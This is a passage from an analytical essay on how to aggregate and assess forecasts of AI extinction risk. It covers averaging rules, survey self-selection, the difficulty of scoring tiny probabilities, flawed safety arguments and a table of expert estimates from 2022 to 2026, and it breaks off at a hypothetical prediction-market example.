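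*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the mean. The mean is the right rule if one respondent has the correct figure and nobody knows which one. In the first row of the table, that would give a two-in-five chance that the true figure is 10%, so the overall chance is about 4%. The mean also suits decisions based on expected losses, since a 10% risk of extinction matters even if three of five advisers dismiss it.

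Another argument for the mean is that when exactly one of several events must happen, the averaged probabilities still sum to 100%. Suppose there are three such events, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives each event a third, while the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

The essay also argues that an unreliable source can't move the mean very far, whereas a single absurdly low answer can lower the geometric mean without limit. The claim about the mean is true in percentage points, since one person in 100 can move it by at most one point, but for a risk of 0.1%, a one-point error is ten times the risk itself.

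A commenter on the essay gives the example of nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes tickets look like a bargain. Another commenter replies that the outlier is sometimes right. Nine people might guess that they are very unlikely to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found that every variant of the COVID-19 virus has it. Someone who sees only the estimates can't tell whether the outlier is mistaken or better informed.

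Supporters of the geometric mean of odds cite two tests in which it beat both the mean and the median. Ville Satopää and colleagues published the first in 2014, using forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. In a later test on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean (lower is better). Those differences are small, and the Metaculus test used no probabilities below 1%, so it can't show which rule works best for much rarer events.

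Random high answers also have little effect on the geometric mean. In the example where 5% of people answer at random, it is 0.14%, close to the 0.1% that everyone else believes. It is sensitive to very low answers, though. If the three low answers in the first row of the table were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the mean would still be 4.0%, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.17% to 0.01%.

The choice between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean depends on why people disagree. If they rely on rival theories of how AI will develop, only one of which can be right, the arithmetic mean makes more sense. If each person has already weighed everyone's arguments, the case for the geometric mean is stronger. The XPT fits neither description neatly, because participants spent months hearing each other's arguments and hardly changed their forecasts.

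### The spread of answers in the XPT

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) combined 163 XPT answers on AI extinction by 2100, from superforecasters and all kinds of experts. Grilo converted each answer to a yearly risk before averaging, and left out answers of exactly zero. The last column below converts his results back to the whole period. The conversion is exact for the median but approximate for the other two.

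| Rule | Yearly risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | a little over 0.4% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| Mean | 0.12% | at most 9% |

The highest of the three yearly figures is 22 times the lowest, though all three come from the same answers. Individual answers vary far more, from about one in a million to 37%, even without the zeros and the most extreme 5% at each end.

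The superforecasters' answers had the widest range of any group. Most of the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1% upward. Fifteen experts on existential risk in general agreed most, but even their answers differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

The combined median of 1.0% lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, and it depends partly on how many people FRI invited from each group. The sample had 88 superforecasters and only 29 AI experts, and the two groups' medians were too far apart for the combined figure to represent a typical forecaster.

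Seven people, six of them superforecasters, gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. Grilo calls such answers unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely sure, and supposes they meant an astronomically small number. Including the zeros lowers the mean by only about 4% and moves the median a few places down the ranked list of answers. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so anyone who uses that average has to drop or replace the zeros.

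The geometric mean is a little over 0.4% without the zeros, about 0.3% if we replace each zero with one in a million, and about 0.2% if we replace each with the lowest nonzero answer, one in 100 billion. So how we treat the answers of seven people, who may all have meant "practically impossible", can halve the result.

### Why AI researchers have a mean three times their median

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people answered a version of the extinction question without a time limit. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The lower half of the answers were all 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean, and the upper half must average at least 27%.

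Careless answers can't explain most of this gap. A quarter of the researchers would have had to answer at random to raise the mean to 16.2% if everyone else had said 5%. That share is several times the error rates in Pew's opt-in polls. If 7% did answer at random, removing them would lower the mean only to 13.7%. A large minority of AI researchers apparently thinks the risk is well above 10%, which a headline of "5%" doesn't show.

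The gap is wide because answers can be far above 5% but not far below it. Forecasts of dates are skewed in the same way. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey that asked experts when human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Nobody could choose a year before 2012, and some chose dates centuries away.

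### Who agrees to answer

Averaging can't correct for people who never took part. According to FRI's report on the XPT, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists often worry about AI extinction. The experts' share is much higher than we would expect among experts in general, and it is probably related to FRI's recruiting through existential risk organisations.

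This could explain the whole gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Suppose 12 of the 29 AI experts had been to such a meetup and gave the 12 highest answers. Without them, the median would be the ninth-lowest answer instead of the fifteenth. Given how evenly the answers were spread, that would be roughly 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. This is the extreme case, and the 42% figure covers experts in every field, not only AI. If meetup attendance were unrelated to people's answers, removing the attendees would change the median little.

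Self-selection can be much stronger at a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard University event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% before it began, to a question adapted from the one for AI researchers. The later date and changes to the question may account for some of the difference from the researchers' answers, but people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical.

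The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a more careful design. The organisers invited everyone with a working email address who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. But only 15% responded, so worried researchers could still be substantially overrepresented.

To check for this, the organisers compared public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations, and 84% for people in Asia. These differences probably didn't raise the extinction estimate much. Researchers in industry and academia both had a median of 5%. Those who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, so more answers from Asia might have raised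 the overall figure.

The organisers also found that only 10.3% of participants had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists can't have made up most of the sample. People who began the survey answered, on average, 96% of the questions they saw. But none of these checks measured what the 85% who didn't respond think about extinction, and two researchers with the same job, country and citation count can have very different fears.

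We can still work out how much a given bias would matter. Suppose researchers in the upper half of the answers were twice as likely to respond as those in the lower half. Correcting for this would lower the mean from 16.2% to between 10.8% and 12.5%, while the median would stay at 5% or fall. A bias of that size is important, but the corrected mean would still be far above the superforecasters' 0.38%.

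Selecting worried people may also mean selecting well-informed ones. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the risk may have convinced them that it was larger, or people who were already worried may have spent more time thinking about it. The organisers point out that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, a sample with fewer worried people would be more representative of AI researchers but less accurate about the risk.

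The XPT's resolved questions give this reply some support. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than the others. But its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all subjects. Besides predicting AI progress, forecasters estimating the risk of extinction have to judge how governments and armies would respond to a dangerous system, and AI researchers have no obvious advantage in judging that.

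## Why forecasts below one percent are hard to check and can be too low

Nobody can tell from a few results whether a forecaster who said 1% should have said 0.1%, because either way the event usually doesn't happen. Finding out takes hundreds or thousands of similar questions, and forecasting tournaments have mostly avoided asking them. Readers therefore have to judge small probabilities of catastrophe by the reasoning behind them, and one mistake in that reasoning can make a tiny estimate far too low.

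### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If the true chance of each event was 1%, the chance of this result was 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the result is good evidence that the forecasts were too high. If the true chance was 0.1%, the chance of seeing no events was 0.999^300, or 74%. But the result does very little to show whether the true chance was 0.1% or 0.01%.

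| Unrelated questions | Chance of no events if each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 3,000 | Almost zero | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 5% |

To cast this much doubt on a probability, the number of questions in which the event doesn't happen has to be about three divided by that probability. That means around 790 questions for the superforecasters' 0.38% and three million for their 1-in-a-million estimate of AI extinction by 2030.

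If exactly one of the 300 events happens, that is also only weak evidence about whether the true rate is 1% or 0.1%. The chance of that result is 15% if the true rate is 1% and 22% if it is 0.1%.

These figures also assume that the events are unrelated. If the 300 questions fall into ten groups, and a single war or financial crisis would decide every question in a group, there are only ten independent tests. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no events is then 90%, so a forecaster who sees none has learned almost nothing.

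### What a wrong answer costs

Scoring rules give forecasters an incentive to state their true beliefs, but that incentive can be very weak for probabilities near zero. Tournaments can use the Brier score or the logarithmic score, a penalty equal to −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The table shows how much a wrong forecast adds to each penalty on average.

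| True chance | Forecast | Average cost in Brier score | Average cost in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.082 |

Under the Brier score, overstating a 0.1% risk tenfold adds about a thirtieth as much to a forecaster's expected penalty as saying 55% when the true probability is 50%. Understating a 1% risk ten-thousandfold adds only slightly more than understating it tenfold. The logarithmic score gives much larger penalties for these errors, especially for estimates that are too low.

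Luck can still make the worse forecaster look better for a long time. Suppose one forecaster always says 0.1% and another always says 1%. Under the logarithmic score, the first scores 0.009 higher than the second each time nothing happens and 2.3 lower each time an event occurs, so one event cancels the lead from about 250 questions without one. If the true chance is 0.1%, the first forecaster is right and will usually be ahead, but an early event could leave them behind for hundreds of questions.

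The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* by changing every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. Forecasts of 0% or 100% made up 19% of their data. The change is sensible for most purposes, but it erases the difference between "impossible" and "one in a hundred".

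### Do skilled forecasters' low answers contain information?

Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise forecasts are more accurate than vague ones, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters.

Researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal categories and rounded each forecast to the middle of its category, so forecasts of 2% and 12% both became about 7%. If people's finer distinctions were only noise, this rounding should not have made the forecasts less accurate.

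Rounding superforecasters' forecasts into categories made their Brier scores 40% worse on the average question and 10% worse on the median question. The loss was largest for forecasts in the two end categories, below 14% or above 86%, where scores got 86% worse on average and 32% worse at the median. With logarithmic scoring, the median loss in those two categories was 55%.

For forecasters as a whole, by contrast, rounding in the end categories made Brier scores 3.4% worse on average but slightly better at the median, and it improved both the mean and median logarithmic scores. Many ordinary forecasters were evidently too confident near 0 and 100%, so moving their answers toward the middle helped about as much as it hurt.

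Even the superforecasters' result doesn't show that they can distinguish 0.1% from 1%, because 7% is far above both. Friedman and colleagues also tried the categories recommended by the US Director of National Intelligence, the lowest of which ends at 5%. Superforecasters' average loss then fell from 40% to 6%. Other categories changed width too, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit came from separating forecasts below 5% from those around 10%. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal categories, each nine percentage points wide, according to a deliberately cautious test.

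Calibration records are also mixed. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners, how likely statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project did better, but outcomes they considered 95% likely happened only about 85% of the time, so outcomes they had in effect given 5% happened about 15% of the time.

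These errors go in the opposite direction from those on Kalshi, where contracts at 5 cents won about 4% of the time. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. People who are too sure that statements are false will often be wrong if nearly half of the statements are true, but rarely if almost none of the events in question happen. It would therefore be a mistake to triple an extinction forecast because officials were wrong about defense spending.

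On Metaculus, whether low forecasts are too low depends on whose forecasts we look at. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) found that forecasts were well calibrated, especially at low probabilities. A forum analysis, *Is there any information on how well-calibrated the community predictions are*, found that individual users' forecasts of 1% and 99% were clearly overconfident, and that events they put below about 20% happened more often than they predicted. Low median forecasts showed no obvious problem, which is another reason to prefer a group's median to one person's answer.

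There is much less evidence on Metaculus' AI questions. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* covers 64 yes-or-no questions, on which the community's Brier score was about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. It concludes that this is too little information to tell whether the community is well calibrated on AI. Even if all 64 questions had been about events with a 1% chance, there would have been a 53% chance that none of them would happen.

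### Forecasts over 5 to 25 years

Most of these forecasts concerned the near future. In the Good Judgment Project, people made them an average of 76 days before the question closed. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that few scored public forecasts extend more than about a year ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many older predictions are also too vague to grade.

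*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare exception. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chances that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also estimated the chances that various borders would change. By 2022, all the 25-year forecasts had resolved. About 12% of the possible nuclear changes and 23% of the possible border changes had happened.

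Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else, where lower is better. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that if we picked one country that became a nuclear power and one that didn't, the specialists' 25-year forecasts would have given the first a higher probability 97% of the time, compared with 89% for generalists. But the follow-up suggests that most of the questions may have been easy. For example, it didn't take much expertise to see that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to test a bomb.

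Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists. They also missed many changes. In 96 of the 1,066 forecasts where they gave a border change less than a 50% chance, the change happened.

The study is strong evidence that some people can forecast decades ahead, but it doesn't show how well they estimate tiny probabilities. Participants answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. Some participants complained that the scale was too coarse, and Tetlock and colleagues agree that they should have used a finer one.

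Until a catastrophe happens, forecasters who give it a lower probability will always score better, whether or not their reasons are good. In 1997, the proliferation specialists in the same study gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years, while the other forecasters gave it 18%. No nuclear war happened, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores for an imaginary history in which a nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

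Long-range forecasts can also be too low because people fail to add up a risk over time. A steady 1% chance of nuclear war each year amounts to 63% over a century, but someone who uses the yearly figure for the whole century will answer 1%. In the study, most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their estimates for later dates by less than a constant risk would imply.

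The XPT's superforecasters show no sign of this mistake in their AI estimates. They gave a 0.03% chance of extinction from AI by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. At a constant yearly risk, the 2100 figure would be about 0.08%, so they apparently expected the yearly risk to increase.

### Surprises in the XPT's first results

An event that XPT participants thought unlikely has already happened. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Participants also underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models.

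| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise at 2.3% proves little, since about one in 43 such forecasts should come true. Four surprises in the same direction are much stronger evidence, but these four were not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four scores. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. If we instead treat the results as one surprise about the speed of AI progress, the experts' forecasts were only about two to four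 times better supported than the superforecasters'.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters, however, on the cost of green hydrogen in 2024. The actual cost was $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

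Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with views on extinction, but 38 questions may be too few to detect a modest relationship.

The results give some reason to trust the participants more than the public. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. That counts somewhat against both of the public's estimates, 2% and 1 in 30 million, but it doesn't establish the right number.

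### When the argument behind a small number is wrong

Even without a track record, we can ask how likely the reasoning behind an estimate is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The probability we want is

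P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million. We think there is a 1% chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the report has no serious flaw and the disaster happens is 0.000001 × 0.99, or just under 1 in a million. The chance that the report is seriously flawed and the disaster happens is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

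The next table shows the total for other assumptions, starting from the same estimate of 1 in a million.

| Chance of a serious flaw | 0.1% risk if flawed | 1% risk if flawed | 10% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

In most of these cases, the report's own figure hardly affects the answer, which depends mostly on two rough guesses. The second is especially hard to make because we have to imagine how dangerous the world would be if we had misunderstood it.

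There is some evidence about the first guess. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that estimated journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the times they give a drug, even though a patient's life may depend on it. These are imperfect comparisons for a safety report that many experts have checked, but they make a flaw rate of 1 in a million hard to believe.

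Physicists have made serious mistakes in high-stakes work too. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The bomb's designers left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, physicists estimated that its chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. They based this on the fact that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk.

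The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. After they corrected for this, their limit on the risk was 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original. So a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger was greater than people thought.

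According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped assess the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, gave an even smaller probability, below 10^−40, that it would create a destructive black hole. No one can be that sure of an argument in physics. Ord and colleagues do praise the collider's safety report for using several separate arguments, each of which would still apply if an earlier one failed. That is the best way to reduce the chance that a single mistake will matter.

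When an estimate is already 1 in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher, so a flaw is more likely to have made it too low than too high. Ord and colleagues agree that for ordinary probabilities, a flaw could just as easily make the estimate too high. The correction doesn't rule out tiny probabilities. We can trust that a lottery ticket has a 1-in-10-million chance of winning because we know how the draw works and have seen many draws.

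The formula is harder to apply to the XPT. The risk in a safety report is calculated from one set of assumptions, but a superforecaster who says 0.38% is supposed to have already allowed for being wrong. If so, correcting the forecast would count the same doubt twice. If not, the correction is still modest for an estimate of that size. A 10% chance that the forecast is seriously flawed, with a 3% risk of extinction if it is, would raise 0.38% to 0.64%. The same assumptions would raise the estimate for 2030 from 1 in a million to about 1 in 330.

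An expert's high estimate can also shrink once we allow for possible mistakes. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 3% based on an argument about how AI systems will pursue goals. If there is an even chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would then be 0.1%, the combined estimate is about 1.6%. Allowing for mistakes moves each estimate toward the probability we would assign without the argument, and people disagree about what that probability is for AI extinction.

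### The Space Shuttle's two failure rates

NASA's Space Shuttle is a rare case in which we can compare a very low estimate of the chance of disaster with a long flight record. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at around 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA would expect to lose one shuttle in 274 years of daily launches. Working engineers put the chance closer to 1 in 100.

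The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. *Challenger* was lost in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, both with everyone aboard, a rate of one loss in about 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and less than 1 in a million if the managers' figure was.

The managers' estimate was therefore too low by a factor of hundreds or more. Ord and colleagues' formula would have improved it, even without new engineering data. Giving the managers a 90% chance of being right and the engineers a 10% chance would have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, which is still too low but a hundred times closer to the engineers' figure.

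*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the *Challenger* decision with decisions about AI. NASA's engineers had no large statistical trials and had to rely on expert judgment, which answers the objection that they had objective probabilities while people who worry about AI have only opinions. But the engineers could test parts and examine boosters that had already flown, whereas there has been no AI takeover to examine. The shuttle shows that an organisation can believe an estimate that is far too low, but not that the 0.38% estimate for AI is one of them.

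### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme events

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer and former options trader, have argued for years about whether we can learn anything about disasters from forecasting tournaments. In a 2022 paper, Taleb and two co-authors called the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the superforecasting programme was never meant for extreme risks. Its sponsors wanted better short-run answers for intelligence analysts, and chose questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They left out questions such as whether more than 100 million people would die in a nuclear war tomorrow, because nearly everyone would get them right. Tetlock and colleagues conceded that the benefits of selecting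 and training forecasters probably shrink toward zero as events get rarer, and that nobody had tested how low the probabilities can go before those benefits disappear.

Tetlock and colleagues also argue that people who reject probabilities still use them. Someone who wants to ban a dangerous technology has to decide which frightening stories to take seriously, which requires some idea of which are more likely. Governments can't prepare fully for every threat. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if early warnings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

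In their rejoinder, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, object that the chance of crossing a threshold is a poor guide to the harm beyond it. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that a disaster kills more than *x* people. The expected number of deaths from disasters that kill more than *K* is

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*,

where the integral covers every size above *K*. Multiplying the probability by the threshold gives only the first part. When very large disasters account for much of the total harm, the second part can be far bigger.

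Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. Multiplying 1% by a million gives 10,000 expected deaths. Now suppose that above a million, the chance of exceeding a given death toll halves each time the toll quadruples, up to the world's 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is then about 1.8 million. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on the 1% and still give a government a badly misleading idea of the danger.

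Taleb and colleagues also show that a small error in a probability can correspond to an enormous error in the size of an event. In the same example, a forecaster who halves the probability is describing a pandemic four times as large. They prefer to study the whole range of possible outcomes, and they doubt that better estimates of single probabilities help people make decisions. They ask what a military planner would do differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%.

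This objection matters less for extinction than for pandemics or wars, because the size of the loss is already part of the question. The XPT defines an AI catastrophe as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the death toll among people alive today can vary by at most a factor of ten. The probabilities are much less certain, since superforecasters' answers on extinction span a factor of 100 billion.

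They also disagree about whether forecasting skill can extend to such rare events. Taleb and colleagues see no reason to think it does, while Tetlock and colleagues think it might. Tetlock and colleagues would switch from the Brier score to the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes giving tiny probabilities to things that happen. That would make forecasters more careful about answering 0.0001%, but it would still take about 300 independent questions to show that even a 1% forecast was too high.

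## What the reported AI catastrophe estimates still tell us

No one will be able to tell from outcomes any time soon whether 1% or 10% is the better estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe, but people who work on AI keep publishing estimates, and several from 2026 are around 10%. In September, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes his post to criticise it. Common Dreams adds that Hubinger considers present models low-risk. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

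### Estimates as of late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers answers from May 19 to June 10, 2026. FRI used the XPT's definition of a catastrophe but asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

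The figures from AI Impacts' big survey of AI researchers date from October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists those results only as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could hold that policy view as easily as someone who puts it at 30%.

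In November 2026, Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all* (2026) records much higher personal estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | How they answered | Estimate |
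|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 (historical) | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Tournament forecast | 2.13% (median) |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 (historical) | Same | 2100 | Tournament forecast | 12% (median) |
| AI researchers, October 2023 (historical) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Questionnaire | 5% (median) |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | Same, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | Choice of seven ranges | 40–60% (median range) |
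| LEAP experts, May–June 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Panel survey | 2% (median) |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026, rapid progress | Same | 2100 | Panel survey | 10% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Social media post | Above 10% |
| Marcus Williams, September 2026 | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | Reported remark | 70% |
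| Geoffrey Irving, by October 2026 | Extinction | None | Interview | About 50% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Number from 0 to 1 | 10% (median) |

### The same 10% for different events

Three of these estimates are at or just above 10%, but they are for different events. Hubinger's estimate is for the death of everyone within ten years. The LEAP experts' 10% is for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress. The language models' 10% has no deadline and includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

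To compare Hubinger with the LEAP experts, we need the experts' figure for about 2036. Assuming rapid progress, they gave 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, so it should be somewhere in between. Hubinger's figure is at least twice as high, and it is for a much worse disaster. In the XPT, both groups thought AI extinction was four to six times less likely than AI catastrophe. If the LEAP experts think the same, Hubinger's figure is probably around ten or more times theirs for a comparable disaster.

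People also lose track of deadlines when they repeat estimates. Shendruk describes Hubinger's ten-year estimate as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. That assigns the same risk to a little over four years, which more than doubles the yearly rate.

The deadline can matter more than who is forecasting. Moving it from 2030 to 2100 multiplied the LEAP experts' median estimate by 25 under slow progress (from 0.08% to 2%) and by ten under rapid progress. The XPT's experts and superforecasters gave estimates of extinction by 2100 that differed only by a factor of eight.

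Much of the disagreement between groups disappears when they estimate the same event by the same deadline. For AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, the medians in the table run from 2% to 12%. The whole table runs from 2% to 70%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The paper also points out that people on such lists mean different things by "doom". Medians leave out disagreement within each group, so the sixfold range understates how far apart individuals are.

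If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and equally likely, the LEAP medians would average 6%, half the XPT experts' figure. This difference doesn't show that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026, because FRI asked different people each time, and many of the XPT's experts had links to effective altruism.

### How wording moved the researchers' answers

AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher in the 2023 survey one of three versions of the extinction question, so any difference between the groups' answers must come from wording or chance. The median answer was 5% for the basic version, 10% for the version that specified a loss of control over AI, and 5% for the version that added a 100-year deadline.

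According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. So a newspaper could accurately attribute that view to either a minority or a majority of them.

The mean estimate was 16.2% without the deadline and 14.4% with it, but a gap of that size could be chance, given the number of respondents and how widely their answers varied. The researchers surveyed may expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

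*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also reports 2,704 responses to a differently structured question, about the long-run impact of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave probabilities for five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The mean probability for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%.

That is little more than half of 16.2%. It should have been higher, because extinction is only one way for the impact to be extremely bad, and the question assumed that such powerful machines would arrive. Partition dependence would explain the drop, since this question had five options and the other had only two. The median was 5% on both questions, so the different structure mostly affected the high answers.

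Changes in wording shifted the researchers' answers by a factor of about two, while the public's answers changed 600,000-fold when FRI switched from percentages to odds and added examples. This comparison is biased in the researchers' favor, because AI Impacts varied the description of the event and never showed them a list of examples such as lightning strikes and lottery-like odds.

### Correcting a price of 8 cents

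A hypothetical contract pays one dollar if AI causes a severe disaster within four years, and YES trades at 8 cents. We can assume at first that the exchange would survive the disaster and pay.

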